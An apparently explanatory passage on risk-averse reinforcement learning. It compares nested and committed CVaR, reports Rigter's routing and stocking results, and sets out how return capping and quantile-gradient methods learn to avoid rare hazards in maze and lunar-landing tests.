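Not everyone accepts commitment as a solution. The committed agent ignores risk at the second decision, and *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning via Dynamic Time-Consistent Risk Measures* (2023) cites a similar case, in which a cautious investor becomes indifferent to risk midway, as irrational. The alternative is a nested measure, in which the agent computes the CVaR of the last step, treats it as a fixed result, computes the CVaR of the step before, and so on to the start. Its later choices then always agree with its earlier ones.

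But nested CVaR compounds caution at each step. Suppose the hazard in the running example strikes only if three things go wrong in sequence, each with a probability of 1 in 100. At α = 0.01, CVaR on the total raises the hazard's probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. Nested CVaR raises each of the three probabilities to 1 and so treats the hazard as certain, which leads the designer to choose the idle program. The result therefore depends on how many steps the designer divides the accident into. In an extended version of Gagne and Dayan's example, an agent using nested CVaR accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 5.

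Gagne and Dayan also compared the three approaches on a small grid. The agent could leave on the right for a reward of 3 or on the left for a loss of 2. It sometimes slipped towards a pit that caused a loss of 15, and it slipped twice as often when moving right. At α = 0.18, the committed agent always headed for the reward. The agent that re-evaluated its plan set out for the reward but turned back after slipping, and the nested agent quit at the start. At much higher or lower values of α, the three behaved more alike.

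### What the caution loses on average

In his thesis, Rigter measured how much average performance an agent gives up for a better CVaR. One test used traffic-sensor data to model journeys across Los Angeles. The table shows journey times in minutes over 20,000 simulated trips.

| Route planning | Average of the slowest 2% | Average of all trips |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average time | 316 | 120 |
| Best CVaR at α = 0.02 | 210 | 167 |
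| Best CVaR, then lowest average time | 211 | 164 |

Optimizing for CVaR shortened the slowest trips by more than 100 minutes but made the average trip about 45 minutes longer. A traveller with a plane to catch might want this, but a delivery company that cares about total driving time wouldn't.

The last row is Rigter's own method. CVaR ignores everything outside the worst fraction of runs, so several policies can have the same CVaR. The earlier algorithm stays cautious even after a run has gone so well that it can no longer end among the worst 2%. Rigter's method then starts taking risks, as long as they can't bring the final result into the worst fraction. This made little difference to the journeys. In a shop-stocking task, though, it raised average profit from 114 to 150 and left profit in the worst 2% of runs at about 13. Maximising average profit gave an average of 164, but a loss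 of about 16 in the worst 2%.

In another betting game, the agent started with 5 units and had a 75% chance of winning each of ten rounds. With α = 0.02, it never bet and always finished with 5 units, which resembles choosing the idle program. An agent that maximised its average finished with about 42 units, but lost everything in its worst 2% of games. Losing streaks were common enough to make up the worst 2% of games, so CVaR was close to a worst-case rule.

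### Learning from the worst runs

Rigter's method plans with a known model. Agents that learn from trial runs face a further difficulty, because the standard method runs the current policy many times, keeps the worst fraction α of the runs and adjusts the policy to improve those. At α = 0.05 it discards 95% of its data, as Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Return Capping*. It therefore learns nothing from the runs that went well, even if the agent's own choices made them go well. If the worst runs all have the same score, the method gives no direction for changing the policy, so learning stops.

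For a rare hazard, the method may not only waste data but also make the agent less safe. At α = 0.01, it keeps the worst 100 runs from a batch of 10,000, but there is a 99% chance that the batch doesn't contain the hazard. In that case, the lowest scores belong to runs that included the check, which earn 0.99 instead of 1. The agent then either learns nothing from the batch or learns to drop the check.

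Mead and colleagues keep every run but cap its score, so all results above the cap count the same. They prove that maximising the average capped score also maximises CVaR, provided the cap equals the VaR of the best policy. In the running example at α = 0.01, this cap is 0.99. The plain program then gains nothing from skipping the check in ordinary runs. Its average capped score is 0.989, compared with 0.990 for the checking program.

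They tested the method in a maze where the shortest route passed a guard. The guard was present in 20% of runs and imposed a penalty that averaged 32, twice the reward for reaching the goal. At α = 0.05, the best policy was to take the long way round. Each method had six training runs:

- With the standard method, no agent learned to reach the goal.
- With an improved version of it, two agents learned the safe route, one took the short route and three never reached the goal.
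- With capped scores, all six learned the safe route.

The designer doesn't know the correct cap in advance, so the method estimates it during training and keeps it at or above a chosen minimum. In the mazes, setting this minimum to the theoretically correct value made the results worse, because agents settled on the short route before they found the long one.

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) found capping less reliable. It adds a second training signal based on VaR, which can use all the runs, and compares this method with several others, training each ten times. In a similar maze, the standard method failed, and capping reached high scores but didn't always find the safe route. The new method found it quickly and kept to it. In a simulated Moon landing where one side of the landing area gave unpredictable rewards, only the new method almost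 always landed on the other side.

The two papers used different mazes and training procedures. Luo and Delage based each policy update on only 20 runs, so in their maze, with α = 0.1, the standard method learned from just two runs per update. Their comparison shows which method learns best from few runs, but they leave open whether their VaR training always converges to the best policy.

Even the best of these results concern dangers that agents met often during training. A hazard that appears in one run in a million is a very different problem from a penalty that appears in one run in five, because training may never produce any data about it for a method to reuse. Both papers mention an earlier approach that samples high-risk conditions more often, but it requires control over the environment's randomness. The designer would also have to know about the hazard beforehand and get its probability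 from another source, as with deliberate tests for it.
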